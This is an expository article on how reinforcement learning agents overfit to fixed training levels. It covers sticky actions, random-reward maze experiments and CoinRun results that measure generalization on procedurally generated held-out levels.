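# Overfitting to fixed training levels and testing on procedurally generated held-out levels in reinforcement learning

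## Levels, seeds and the difference between training and test performance

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Programs that learn video games this way can play their training levels almost perfectly and still fail on new levels with the same rules and controls. This failure is a form of overfitting, in which a program fits the particulars of its training material at the expense of what it was meant to learn. Since 2018, researchers have measured it by generating many levels, training programs on some and testing them on the rest.

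### A small game

In an invented maze game, a robot starts on one square of a grid and a door lies on another, with walls in between. At every step the agent, the learning program, receives an observation (a picture of the maze) and chooses whether to move up, down, left or right. The game then moves the robot and gives a reward of 10 if the robot has reached the door and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt at the maze, and it ends when the robot reaches the door or after 50 steps. The return is the total reward collected in the episode, so here it is either 10 or 0.

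The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into probabilities over actions. For one picture it might give 70% to "up", 20% to "left" and 5% to each of the other two. There are too many possible pictures to list in a table, so the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes pixel values as input and outputs the four probabilities. Training changes the weights until high returns become common. Most overfitting arises because the reward determines only how well the outputs must work on the pictures the agent has met, not which features of those pictures the network relies on.

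The most widely used algorithm in this literature is PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more probable. It also removes the incentive to change any action's probability by much in a single update.

### Levels, seeds and contexts

A level is one specific maze, with its own walls, starting square, door and colours. A level generator is a program that builds a maze from a number, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same maze. A researcher can therefore specify a training set of 200 levels by listing 200 seeds. The generator also determines which mazes are possible and how likely each one is. If its code never puts the door in the left half of the grid, no seed will produce a maze with the door there.

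Seeds are labels and nothing more. Maze 12 need not resemble maze 13 any more than it resembles maze 9,000. Some other benchmarks describe each variant with meaningful numbers instead, for example the colours of objects or the angle of the camera. (Papers also use "seed" for the number behind the random choices of a training run, such as the network's initial weights. "Training-run seed" keeps the two apart.)

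The usual mathematical model for this setting extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a single environment. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a context c. Their motivating example was a website, where a visitor's age, location and device affect how the visitor responds to a page but don't change during the visit. The model has a set of contexts and a function that assigns each context c its own decision process M(c). These processes share states and actions but can differ in their transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. The environment picks a context at the start of an episode and keeps it until the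 episode ends.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the model to generated games. The seed is the context, one level is one M(c), and the game is the whole collection. Under their definition, the context cannot change during an episode, but the agent may or may not observe it. In the maze game, the agent sees only the picture, not the seed, though a picture of the whole maze may be enough to identify it. *Before We Adapt* (2026) still describes most work on this kind of generalization as using contextual decision processes.

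With contexts in place, performance on a set of levels has a short definition. Write R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π on level c. Then, for a set of levels C,

J(π; C) = the average of R(π, c) over the levels c in C,

with each level weighted by its probability if some are likelier than others. The generalization gap is

gap(π) = J(π; training levels) − J(π; held-out levels),

where held-out levels are those kept back from training. In supervised learning the subtraction runs the other way, because there the quantity is an error that should be small and here it is a reward that should be large. The test is zero-shot: the agent gets no further training on the held-out levels.

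Suppose the robot has practised on four mazes and reaches the door in 100%, 100%, 90% and 90% of its attempts. The expected returns are 10, 10, 9 and 9, so J on the training levels is 9.5. On four held-out mazes it succeeds in 100%, 60%, 40% and 0% of attempts, which gives returns of 10, 6, 4 and 0, and a J of 5. The gap is 4.5. This number does not show that the robot always solves one of the new mazes and never solves another. It should also be reported with both values of J, because an agent that scores 3 on both sets has a gap of zero but performs worse on both. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, nonetheless calls the gap "the field's headline transfer metric", which fairly describes how papers use it.

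### Why there was no test set

The same problem is familiar in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". A network with enough weights can memorize the label of each training photograph, perhaps from a background detail, and then do badly on new ones. The standard precaution is to set part of the data aside before training and score the network on it. Both parts usually come from the same source, so that a difference in score reflects the network rather than a change in the photographs.

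Reinforcement learning developed without the habit of splitting data into training and test sets. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) point out that there is no fixed data set to split, because the agent's own actions determine what data it sees and a simulator can supply as much new data as anyone wants. Using fresh episodes for each evaluation seemed to be enough protection, so they judged that "data overfitting", in which a learned policy or classifier fits its particular training data too closely, was typically not a concern in their field.

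They worried instead that a designer with unlimited access to a simulator could keep adjusting a learning algorithm until it suited that one environment and little else, which they call environment overfitting. Their extreme example uses Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. An "algorithm" that contains the best policy from the start will outscore every competitor that has to learn one.

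Their remedy was to evaluate on many environments drawn from a distribution, using some for tuning and fresh ones for the final test. In their demonstration, they tuned on 25 variants of each task and tested on 100 others. This setup is very nearly a contextual decision process with a split between training and test, and it came four years before the work of Hallak and colleagues. But the agent still learned from scratch inside each test environment, so the split tested learning algorithms rather than finished policies.

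Whiteson and colleagues (2011) consider an agent tailored to the chosen distribution to be fit to it, not overfit, because choosing a distribution declares how much generality one wants. But the distribution may only approximate the conditions people care about, and then a designer can do well on the distribution and badly on the real target, which they call uncertainty overfitting. An agent that can play any maze from one generator, but no other mazes, is in this position. Whiteson and colleagues suggest keeping the distribution secret and letting a neutral third party run the test, which they consider practical for competitions but probably infeasible for comparing agents over many years.

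Their reassurance about data overfitting has held up less well, because it applies only when the fresh data is really new. If the simulator reuses the same ten levels, each new episode is another attempt at an old level. The levels are then the training sample, and a policy can overfit to them as a classifier can overfit to its training photographs.

The most influential benchmark of the period tested policies on the same games they had trained on. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) made dozens of Atari 2600 games available to learning agents through one interface. Citing the supervised-learning rule that test data should be kept separate from training data, they tuned their methods on five games and kept fifty others for the final evaluation. On each of those fifty, though, the agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then received its score from 500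 further episodes of the same game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that later work was inconsistent even in keeping tuning games separate from evaluation games, with some researchers choosing their settings on the entire suite and others game by game.

### The Sonic benchmark

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI complained that reinforcement learning research tends to "train on the test set", and they offered a benchmark with separate training and test levels. It uses 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. The agent sees the screen image and acts by pressing combinations of buttons. Its reward grows as Sonic moves to the right, up to 9,000 for reaching the end of a level, plus as much as 1,000 for speed. An episode ends when the agent finishes the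 level, loses a life or has played for about five minutes.

"Gotta Learn Fast" chose its test levels by picking zones (themed regions of a game) at random and holding out one act, or stage, from each. Acts within a zone tend to share objects and textures, so the test levels mostly put familiar elements in new layouts. An agent could play each test level for a million steps, about 18 hours of game time, and keep learning throughout. Its score was averaged over all the episodes in that period. This test was meant to be easier than zero-shot transfer and harder than unlimited practice. The score therefore reflects both what an agent brings from the training levels and how quickly it learns a new one.

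On the Sonic benchmark, the best agent that practiced on the training levels scored 3,128, compared with 2,749 for the best agent that didn't, while human players averaged 7,438. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) later wrote in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents struggled to generalize from so few training levels and that progress was hard to measure. Human designers had made every Sonic level, so the supply was fixed. Generating levels by program removes that limit. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) took this approach in CoinRun, the game they introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, and the sixteen games of the Procgen Benchmark later did the same.

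### What counts as new

People use "generalization" for at least three different achievements, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The most modest kind of generalisation is coping with new states of a known level, as when a robot takes a wrong turn in a practice maze, enters a corridor it has never visited, and still finds the door. Kirk and colleagues note that this is what "generalisation" traditionally meant in reinforcement learning, where agents were trained and tested in a single environment. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, make the boundary precise by calling a state reachable if some sequence of actions could have led to it during training. In their grid of four rooms, a new starting square is still a reachable state because the agent could have walked there during training.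 Moving the doorways produces unreachable states because the agent's actions can't change the layout. An agent that had learned the best action in every reachable state would therefore act optimally from any new starting square but might fail once the doorways moved.

Their example also shows that a "new context" can differ little from the contexts seen in training. They treat every starting arrangement as a separate context, so an unseen context may be only a different starting square in a familiar layout. Similarly, if a generator offers little variety, an unseen seed might not produce a maze that differs from the training mazes in any way that matters.

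CoinRun and Procgen measure how well an agent plays new levels from the generator that made its training levels. Researchers call this an in-distribution test because the training and held-out levels come from one distribution, like the training and test photographs in supervised learning. The held-out levels therefore share the generator's regularities. If a maze generator only puts doors in the right half of the grid, the held-out mazes will have their doors there too, and never looking left won't lower an agent's test score.

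That protection is lost when the test levels come from a different source, such as larger mazes, mazes with the door on the left, or mazes that a person drew by hand. A test on such levels is out-of-distribution. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) allows for this in its notation, which has one distribution of contexts for training and another for evaluation, where a context sets physical properties such as gravity or friction. Kirk and colleagues give the practical examples of a robot that trains in simulation and then has to work in a real room, and a car that learns in some cities and drives in others. The formula for the gap still applies, but the result is harder to interpret because levels from another source may be easier or harder in themselves. If the maze robot's return falls by 2 on larger mazes, some or conceivably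 all of that fall may come from the longer walk to the door.

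## How agents memorize levels, and why added randomness does not reveal it

An agent can memorize a level without looking at the screen. In a game with no randomness, the same button presses always lead to the same result, so an agent that finds a good sequence can keep replaying it. Such a policy is open-loop, meaning that its actions don't depend on what it observes, while a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on its observations. In the mid-2010s, researchers concerned about memorization mostly had open-loop policies in mind, and they tried to expose them by adding a little randomness to the game. But neural networks memorize levels in a way that this randomness often fails to expose.

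### Replaying a sequence of actions

Atari games suited open-loop play because the console had no random number source of its own. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that many games got their unpredictability from the human player, who never pressed start at exactly the same moment twice. A program can start at the same moment every time, which removes that unpredictability.

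The Brute, an algorithm that Machado and colleagues describe in detail, is designed to exploit this. It stores the histories it has tried as a tree. In a deterministic game, one visit to a branch reveals its exact reward, so the Brute can work backwards from the ends of the tree and give every choice a value. It then follows the best path found so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix. DQN, the deep-learning algorithm that first reached human level on a large fraction of Atari games, averaged 3,501. The Brute scored much lower than DQN in some other games (1.1 against 32.2 in Freeway), but in an earlier comparison under different rules it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

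The standard defence is sticky actions. At each step, with probability ς, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one:

executed action at time t = the new action, with probability 1 − ς; the previous action, with probability ς.

With ς = 0.25, a memorized sequence soon gets out of step with the game. The Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, sticky actions at 0.25 are now the benchmark's default, chosen because 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag in the controls.

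An alternative is to randomize the start of each episode, either by idling for a random number of steps or by starting from a position that a human player once reached, so the opening of a memorized sequence no longer fits. Machado and colleagues thought this weaker because the game is still deterministic after the start, and they note that methods like the Brute "still perform well" under it. Presumably such a method can store a separate sequence for each starting position.

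A third option is to make the agent's own actions partly random. Hausknecht and Stone tried all three on networks that an evolutionary algorithm had trained in fully deterministic games. Replacing as few as 0.5% of actions with random ones drastically lowered these networks' scores. Random repeats, the forerunner of sticky actions, lowered their scores just as much but hardly affected comparison networks that had evolved with some randomness.

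These tests can therefore expose memorization in neural networks as well as in the Brute. For example, *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports that three agents that had learned the game Breakout without sticky actions lost between 41% and 93% of their reward when sticky actions were switched on. The sample is small, and the agents were unusual because their image-processing layers kept their random initial weights throughout training.

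But testing for open-loop play does not reliably detect memorization, because some open-loop policies transfer well. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), simple oscillators with a few dozen adjustable parameters drove a robot's joints in a fixed rhythm, and the resulting gait transferred from simulation to a real robot. A policy can also respond to every observation and still depend entirely on having seen the level before.

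### Mazes with a separate test set

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) looked for this closed-loop kind of memorization. Their game takes place on a grid with five objects: two diamonds worth +1 each, a bomb and a lightning bolt worth −1 each, and a key that is worth +0.1 and ends the episode. The agent loses 1 if it hasn't taken the key within 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall. The best possible return is 2.1, from collecting both diamonds and then the key. An untrained agent usually runs out of time and finishes below zero.

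The mazes come in three types. "Basic" mazes are empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares, "blocks" mazes are 13 by 13 with eight single obstacles, and "tunnel" mazes are 13 by 13 with internal walls that form long corridors. Each level has an id number, which is the seed for its layout. The agent sees the maze as a stack of simple images that show the walls, the agent and each object separately, so it doesn't have to work out which is which.

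Zhang and colleagues used one pool of ids for training, containing 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, and a separate pool for testing. Their learning algorithm, A3C, runs several copies of the agent at once. Each copy, or worker, plays its own episodes, computes gradients (the changes to the weights that should raise its return) and sends them to a shared network. Four workers did this on the training levels. A fifth played only held-out levels with the current weights and sent back no gradients, so its scores measured zero-shot performance throughout training without affecting the weights.

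In basic mazes, the agents with convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition, reached a return of 2.1 on their training levels whether they had 10 levels or 10,000. On held-out levels, they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000, and 2.1 after 10,000. The generalization gap therefore shrank from 2.2 to zero, but training returns alone would not have shown any difference between these agents.

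These are averages over the best three of 20 training runs, which varied in network design and learning settings. Zhang and colleagues picked the three by their training scores, to filter out runs that had failed to learn at all. That choice somewhat inflates the training averages, but they did not use the held-out scores to make it.

### Rewards that only memory can predict

A large gap shows that something failed to transfer, but not how much a network can memorize, since an agent in a regular maze can always get some of its training score by learning that diamonds are good. To separate memorization from this kind of learning, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a test from image recognition. Three of the four had worked on *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which trained networks on photographs whose labels had been replaced at random. The labels no longer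 had anything to do with the photographs, but the networks still fitted them perfectly, with the same training settings used for the correct labels. On new images they did no better than guessing.

In the maze version, the sign of each object's reward flips with probability p, so a flipped diamond gives a reward of -1 and a flipped bomb gives +1. The level id determines the flips, so each training level has the same rewards every time the agent plays it. Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the rewards to keep the best possible return at 2.1, and redrew the signs whenever every object in a level had a negative reward.

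At p = 0.5, each sign is a coin toss. An object's appearance then carries no information about whether to pick it up, so an agent can do well only by recognizing the level and recalling which objects gave positive rewards there. Four signs matter in each maze (the agent needs the key regardless, to avoid the time penalty), so a near-perfect score on 1,000 mazes requires the network to store about 4,000 random signs.

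The networks memorized the random-reward levels. Convolutional agents trained on 1,000 of them averaged 2.0 in training and −0.1 on held-out levels. The training score dropped noticeably only at 10,000 levels, to 1.2, which is still far more than an agent could get without memorizing. The table gives mean returns in basic mazes as training score / held-out score. The fully connected networks in it have a plainer design than the convolutional ones.

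| Training levels | Convolutional, regular rewards | Fully connected, regular rewards | Convolutional, random rewards | Fully connected, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.6 | 2.1 / −0.6 | 2.1 / −0.4 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.6 | 2.0 / −0.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.1 / 1.6 | 2.0 / −0.1 | 2.0 / −0.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 1.9 | 1.2 / −0.1 | 1.3 / −0.1 |

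### Why the added noise misses it

Zhang and colleagues tried sticky actions and random starts in two roles. As training aids, they were meant to make memorization harder. Random starts raised the held-out scores in basic mazes a little, and sticky actions, or both together, gave similar results. But the agents could still fit random-reward levels almost perfectly. In blocks mazes the combination did make it harder to fit a large number of random levels, while in tunnel mazes it made no significant difference to the training scores. The gap remained large in both. (In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues later got more help from randomness in training.)

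Added noise was also tested as a way to detect overfitting. Agents trained without noise, then played their *training* levels with sticky actions, random starts or both. If the noise worked as it does on the Brute, the overfitted agents' scores should have collapsed. On average, the agents still scored high, including those that failed on held-out levels.

Added randomness does not reveal memorization because the agents already act randomly during training. An A3C agent draws each action from its policy's probabilities, so it constantly strays from its best route and learns from the rewards what to do on the squares where it ends up. It stores something closer to a map of each level than a list of moves. Zhang and colleagues call this a "soft" lookup table. When a sticky action pushes the agent one square to the side, it has probably been on that square before.

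One of their agents was trained on 10 tunnel mazes. In one of those mazes, it collected both diamonds and the key in a little over 30 steps. With sticky actions at 0.25, it took about 45 steps, correcting itself whenever the game moved it the wrong way, and lost only a few hundredths of a point. In a held-out maze, it picked up one nearby diamond and then spent the rest of its 200 steps in the same corner.

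Even a stickiness of 0.99 did not stop this agent on the training level, because in Zhang and colleagues' main version the game repeats the action the agent *proposed* one step earlier. At 0.99 the agent is in effect playing with a one-step delay, which matters little in a slow maze. They also tried a version that repeats the action the game last *executed*, which is how the Atari benchmark's documentation describes sticky actions. In that version, at 0.99, the game repeats its initial "stay" almost indefinitely and every agent fails. The curves for agents with 10 training levels and with 10,000 were almost identical in both versions, so neither version distinguished good agents from bad ones at any setting.

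Random starts revealed memorization better in one case. When the same 10-maze agent began a training level from a square far from its usual route, it got stuck in a corner and tried to walk into walls more than 130 times before time ran out. An agent trained on 10,000 mazes started from the same square and had no trouble, though it left one diamond behind. A random start is a larger disturbance than a sticky action, and it can put the agent in a part of the level it hasn't learned.

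However, an agent can have a complete map and still have memorized everything that matters. Zhang and colleagues show this with an agent trained on 1,000 random-reward mazes. In one of its levels the bomb and the lightning bolt were the valuable objects. The agent collected both, once from its usual start with sticky actions and once from a random start. Its only costly mistake came when a sticky action pushed it onto a diamond. The agent had learned to find its way around mazes in general, because with 1,000 layouts that is probably easier than storing routes for each, but its knowledge of what to collect was worthless anywhere else. (Zhang and colleagues say openly that they picked these episodes as illustrations. The averages are the actual evidence.)

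Something similar happens with images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. Under some conditions the first stage helped with the second, because the networks had learned real properties of the images. Under others it hurt, because their later layers had specialized. A network can both memorize and learn something useful, so whether an agent has memorized its levels may not have a yes-or-no answer.

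Adding noise to known levels has a limited effect because each level has few possible situations. In a basic maze with fixed objects, a situation consists of the agent's position (at most 81 squares) and which of the four collectable objects are left (16 combinations). That makes at most 1,296 situations per level, or about 13,000 for ten levels. Sticky actions and random starts change how often the agent meets each situation, but they never produce a new arrangement of objects, which is what identifies the level.

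More varied starts can still help in training, by breaking false associations. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which an agent has to reach the centre of a cross. In each of four training levels, the agent starts from a different arm and the background is a different colour. Along the best routes, colour perfectly predicts the right move, so the agent can learn "on this colour, go left" and then fail on a white background. If it also practises from the other arms of each cross, colour no longer predicts the right move and the agent has to use its position. Varied starts don't help in this way in the random-reward mazes, because the link between a level's appearance and its rewards is real and holds from every starting square.

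Sticky actions and random starts therefore measure how well a policy copes with disturbances on its training levels, which is useful to know, especially for a robot. But Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test levels even when the environment is already noisy, and their results strongly support this.

### Why the same networks can generalize

The convolutional agents trained on 1,000 regular levels mostly learned the rules, and scored 2.0 on held-out mazes. If a network can store 4,000 coin tosses, it could presumably have memorized each regular maze instead.

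The networks' architecture is part of the explanation. A convolutional network passes the same small filters over every part of the picture, so a filter that responds to a diamond in one corner responds to diamonds everywhere. A fully connected network has separate weights for every position, so what it learns about a diamond on one square doesn't automatically apply to another. In a regular maze, a diamond is worth +1 wherever it lies, and random flips remove this kind of regularity, which shared filters capture.

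The comparison in the table fits this account. On regular mazes, fully connected networks also reached 2.1 in training, but they scored consistently lower than convolutional networks on held-out levels, with 0.9 against 1.2 after training on 100 levels and 1.6 against 2.0 after training on 1,000. On random-reward mazes, where shared filters don't help, fully connected networks memorized about as well as convolutional ones, or slightly better.

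The fully connected networks' slight advantage in memorizing does not explain why the convolutional networks generalized better. Zhang and colleagues also trained larger convolutional networks, which scored 1.6 in training on 10,000 random-reward levels, compared with 1.3 for the fully connected ones. Although these larger networks memorized more, they still generalized better on regular mazes, with held-out scores of 1.4 after training on 100 levels and 2.0 after 1,000. Generalization depended on whether the network's built-in preferences, its inductive bias, matched the regularities of the task.

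Why such preferences should work at all is in dispute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks decades-old theory covers it. A model may be able to represent almost anything, so long as it has a "soft" preference for simple solutions and uses complicated ones only when the data demands them. Wilson relies on bounds such as this one:

expected error ≤ training error + Δ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

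Here h is the solution that training finds, P(h) is the weight assigned to h before seeing the data, n is the number of training examples, Δ is the range of possible errors, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Simple solutions get a large P(h). If each extra bit of description halves the weight, a solution described in b bits has ln(1/P(h)) ≈ 0.69b.

The bound applies to the mazes if we treat each training level as one example and the shortfall from 2.1 as the error. Suppose the rule "collect diamonds, avoid bombs, take the key", with everything needed to carry it out, takes 400 bits to write down. Ignoring the small δ term, the square root is about 3.7 for 10 levels, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the whole range of errors. For 10,000 levels it is about 0.12. A policy that memorizes random rewards needs at least four bits for every level, so its description grows in proportion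 to the training set. The square root is then at least 1.18 for any number of levels, and the bound still guarantees nothing. A real network takes far more than 400 bits to write down, but the length of a rule still doesn't depend on the number of levels, as the length of a list of answers does.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, don't think that appeals to simplicity settle the matter. The number of bits a solution takes depends on the language used to write it down, so a solution that is short in one language can be long in another. Classical theory has theorems that connect a simple *class* of solutions to good generalization, but the random-label results show that neural networks don't choose from a simple class. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual solution. Wilson's bound holds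 for any weighting P chosen in advance, even one that favours lists over rules, so it can't explain why the weighting that comes with real networks suits real tasks.

The maze evidence seems to favor Sterkenburg and colleagues' view. Shared filters helped because diamonds have the same value everywhere in these mazes, which is a property of the mazes, not of simplicity in general. Zhang and colleagues took much the same view in 2018, when they wrote that formally describing the match between a network's bias and a task's was still an open problem.

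A good training score does not determine how an agent behaves outside its training levels. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels still differed substantially on images they hadn't seen.

### Beyond small mazes

The 2018 experiments used small grids, five objects and a single learning algorithm. The agents received clean symbolic pictures, and nothing in the mazes moved except the agent. A delayed step does almost no harm there, but in Breakout a late paddle misses the ball. This may be why sticky actions badly hurt Norton's agents but had little effect on the maze agents. The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. Even within the study, agents in tunnel mazes needed more than 1,000 training levels before their held-out scores came close to their scores on the training levels with added noise.

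The basic finding has also held up in continuous control. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Amy Zhang, 2018) concluded that memorization is effectively inevitable if the random seed never changes and training runs long enough. The agents in that study overfitted more when their observations came from natural data.

The more recent *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) used a version of PPO to train agents to break into simulated computer networks that they could see only part of at a time. Agents that practised on the same four networks averaged 195 on them but failed badly on 100 new ones. Agents that met newly generated networks throughout training averaged 167 on both training and new networks, so the agents that had memorized four networks would have looked better on training scores alone.

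## CoinRun and the number of training levels an agent needs

In the 2018 experiments with small mazes, agents needed roughly 1,000 to 10,000 training levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to study how many levels agents need in something closer to an ordinary video game. The character runs and jumps, enemies move, and the agent sees only a 64-by-64-pixel colour image. They kept the game simple enough for existing algorithms to learn to play it almost perfectly, given enough levels and time. A poor test score therefore points to too few training levels rather than too hard a game.

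### From a seed to a level

The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only coin is at the far right. The obstacles in between include buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, and chasms with lava at the bottom (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding RL Vision*). Touching an obstacle kills the character immediately. Only the coin gives a reward, and the reward is fixed. The episode ends when the agent takes the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 steps. Average return is therefore the share of levels completed multiplied by a constant, so the scores below are given as percentages of levels completed.

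To build a level, the generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty affects how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. The seed determines all these random choices. An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, depending on the difficulty.

A single image doesn't show how fast the character is moving, so CoinRun paints two small squares in the top left corner, whose shades indicate the character's horizontal and vertical speed. This lets a network without memory choose each action from the current image alone. The coin is always at the far right, so testing on held-out levels can't distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that simply runs right.

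### Results for nine training sets

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight had fixed training sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and each episode used a random level from the set. The ninth had an unbounded set, with a new random seed for each episode. Each agent then played 10,000 test episodes on levels drawn from the generator's full distribution, with no further training. The researchers ran the experiment five times, generating new training sets each time. This matters most for the small sets, since one set of 100 levels may by chance be more instructive than another.

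They did this with two convolutional networks. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers and comes from the DQN work on Atari games published in *Nature*. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and comes from IMPALA, a later training system. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, with gaps calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Training levels | Nature: training | Nature: test | Nature: gap | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: test | IMPALA: gap |
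|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The number of training levels an agent needs in CoinRun depends on its network. When trained on 100 levels, Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN perform almost identically, completing nearly all their training levels and about two thirds of new ones. When trained on 4,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN completes 95.9% of new levels, which is more than Nature-CNN completes even with unlimited training levels.

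The gap also shrinks for different reasons in the two networks. As the number of training levels rises from 100 to 16,000, Nature-CNN's gap falls by 31 points, but 10 of those come from a lower score on the training levels. IMPALA-CNN's gap falls by about 32.5 points, nearly all from better play on new levels.

In the unbounded row, every training level is new to the agent, so the training score is really a second test score and the true gap should be zero. The measured gaps are 0.8 and −0.2, which gives an idea of the noise to expect. IMPALA-CNN's gap of 0.3 with 16,000 levels is within that noise. Nature-CNN's gap of 1.7 is harder to interpret, but its test score rises by another 2.5 points between 16,000 levels and the unbounded set, so it still benefited from additional levels.

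At 500 levels both gaps are wide enough to show whether a change to the training method helps. Cobbe and colleagues therefore used 500 levels for their experiments with regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting) and suggested that other researchers train on the same 500.

All nine agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with more levels played each level less often. In OpenAI's summary, Cobbe and colleagues put the average episode at 100 steps and the total at roughly 2 million levels for the unbounded agent, so an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times and an agent with 16,000 levels about 125 times. (They put it at "thousands to millions" of times, which doesn't fit their own numbers.) The unbounded agent plays almost every level only once and does best on the test, so new levels evidently help more than extra practice on old ones.

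Hilton and colleagues later measured a similar curve with their own five-layer network, training two agents for each number of levels. Test scores were 62% and 64% with 100 levels, about 74% with 1,000, 90% with 3,000, 97.5% with 10,000 and 99.3% with 100,000. Training scores stayed above 99% for every number of levels. With 1,000 levels, their network did about as well as Nature-CNN and clearly worse than IMPALA-CNN, but with enough levels it scored higher than both.

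Hilton and colleagues also examined what the agents had learned. Besides the policy, each agent had a second output that estimated its chance of reaching the coin, discounted slightly for each remaining step. In the agent trained on 100 levels, this estimate rose smoothly over the course of a level, and irrelevant background objects in the image affected it most. They concluded that the agent had probably memorized how much time was left in each level. Such memorization doesn't help in levels the agent hasn't seen.

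### Whether the test levels are really new

The CoinRun experiment doesn't explicitly exclude training levels from the test. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues say in their code documentation that they rely on chance to avoid overlap, and that the probability of any is negligible. A short calculation shows how far that is true.

There are 2³² possible seeds, or about 4.3 billion. If an agent has trained on 2 million of them, the probability that a random test level is one it has seen is about 1 in 2,150. In 10,000 test episodes, the agent should meet about five levels it has played before, probably once each. Even if that one earlier attempt had turned certain failure into certain success on all five, the test score would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. For an agent trained on 16,000 levels, the expected number of familiar levels in the whole test is about 0.04.

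The same documentation describes the test levels as "high difficulty". If the training levels were easier, some of the gap would come from the difference in difficulty rather than from overfitting. But agents trained on an unbounded set of levels score the same on both kinds of level, to within the noise, which is evidence against such a difference.

However, the calculation is about seeds, and a new seed can still produce a level very similar to an old one, particularly among short, easy levels.

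### Harder games and rising training scores

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other games, both of which require memory. They used IMPALA-CNN and added an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next.

The first game, RandomMazes, has square mazes with sides of 3 to 25 cells. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which removes walls in random order but keeps a wall if the cells on either side are already connected, so exactly one route links any two cells. The agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch around it and has 500 steps to find the goal. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 mazes, the figures were 99% and 87%, a gap of almost 12 points, whereas IMPALA-CNN had essentially no gap in CoinRun with that many levels. The gap in RandomMazes closed only at about 128,000 mazes.

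The mazes look far simpler than CoinRun, so visual complexity can't explain why agents need more training levels for them. One likely reason is that running right and jumping is a decent start in any CoinRun level, while no single direction is a good first choice in every maze. The maze agent also uses a different network, which includes an LSTM. Cobbe and colleagues say it's unclear how well LSTMs suit this kind of task, and an agent with a better form of memory might need fewer mazes.

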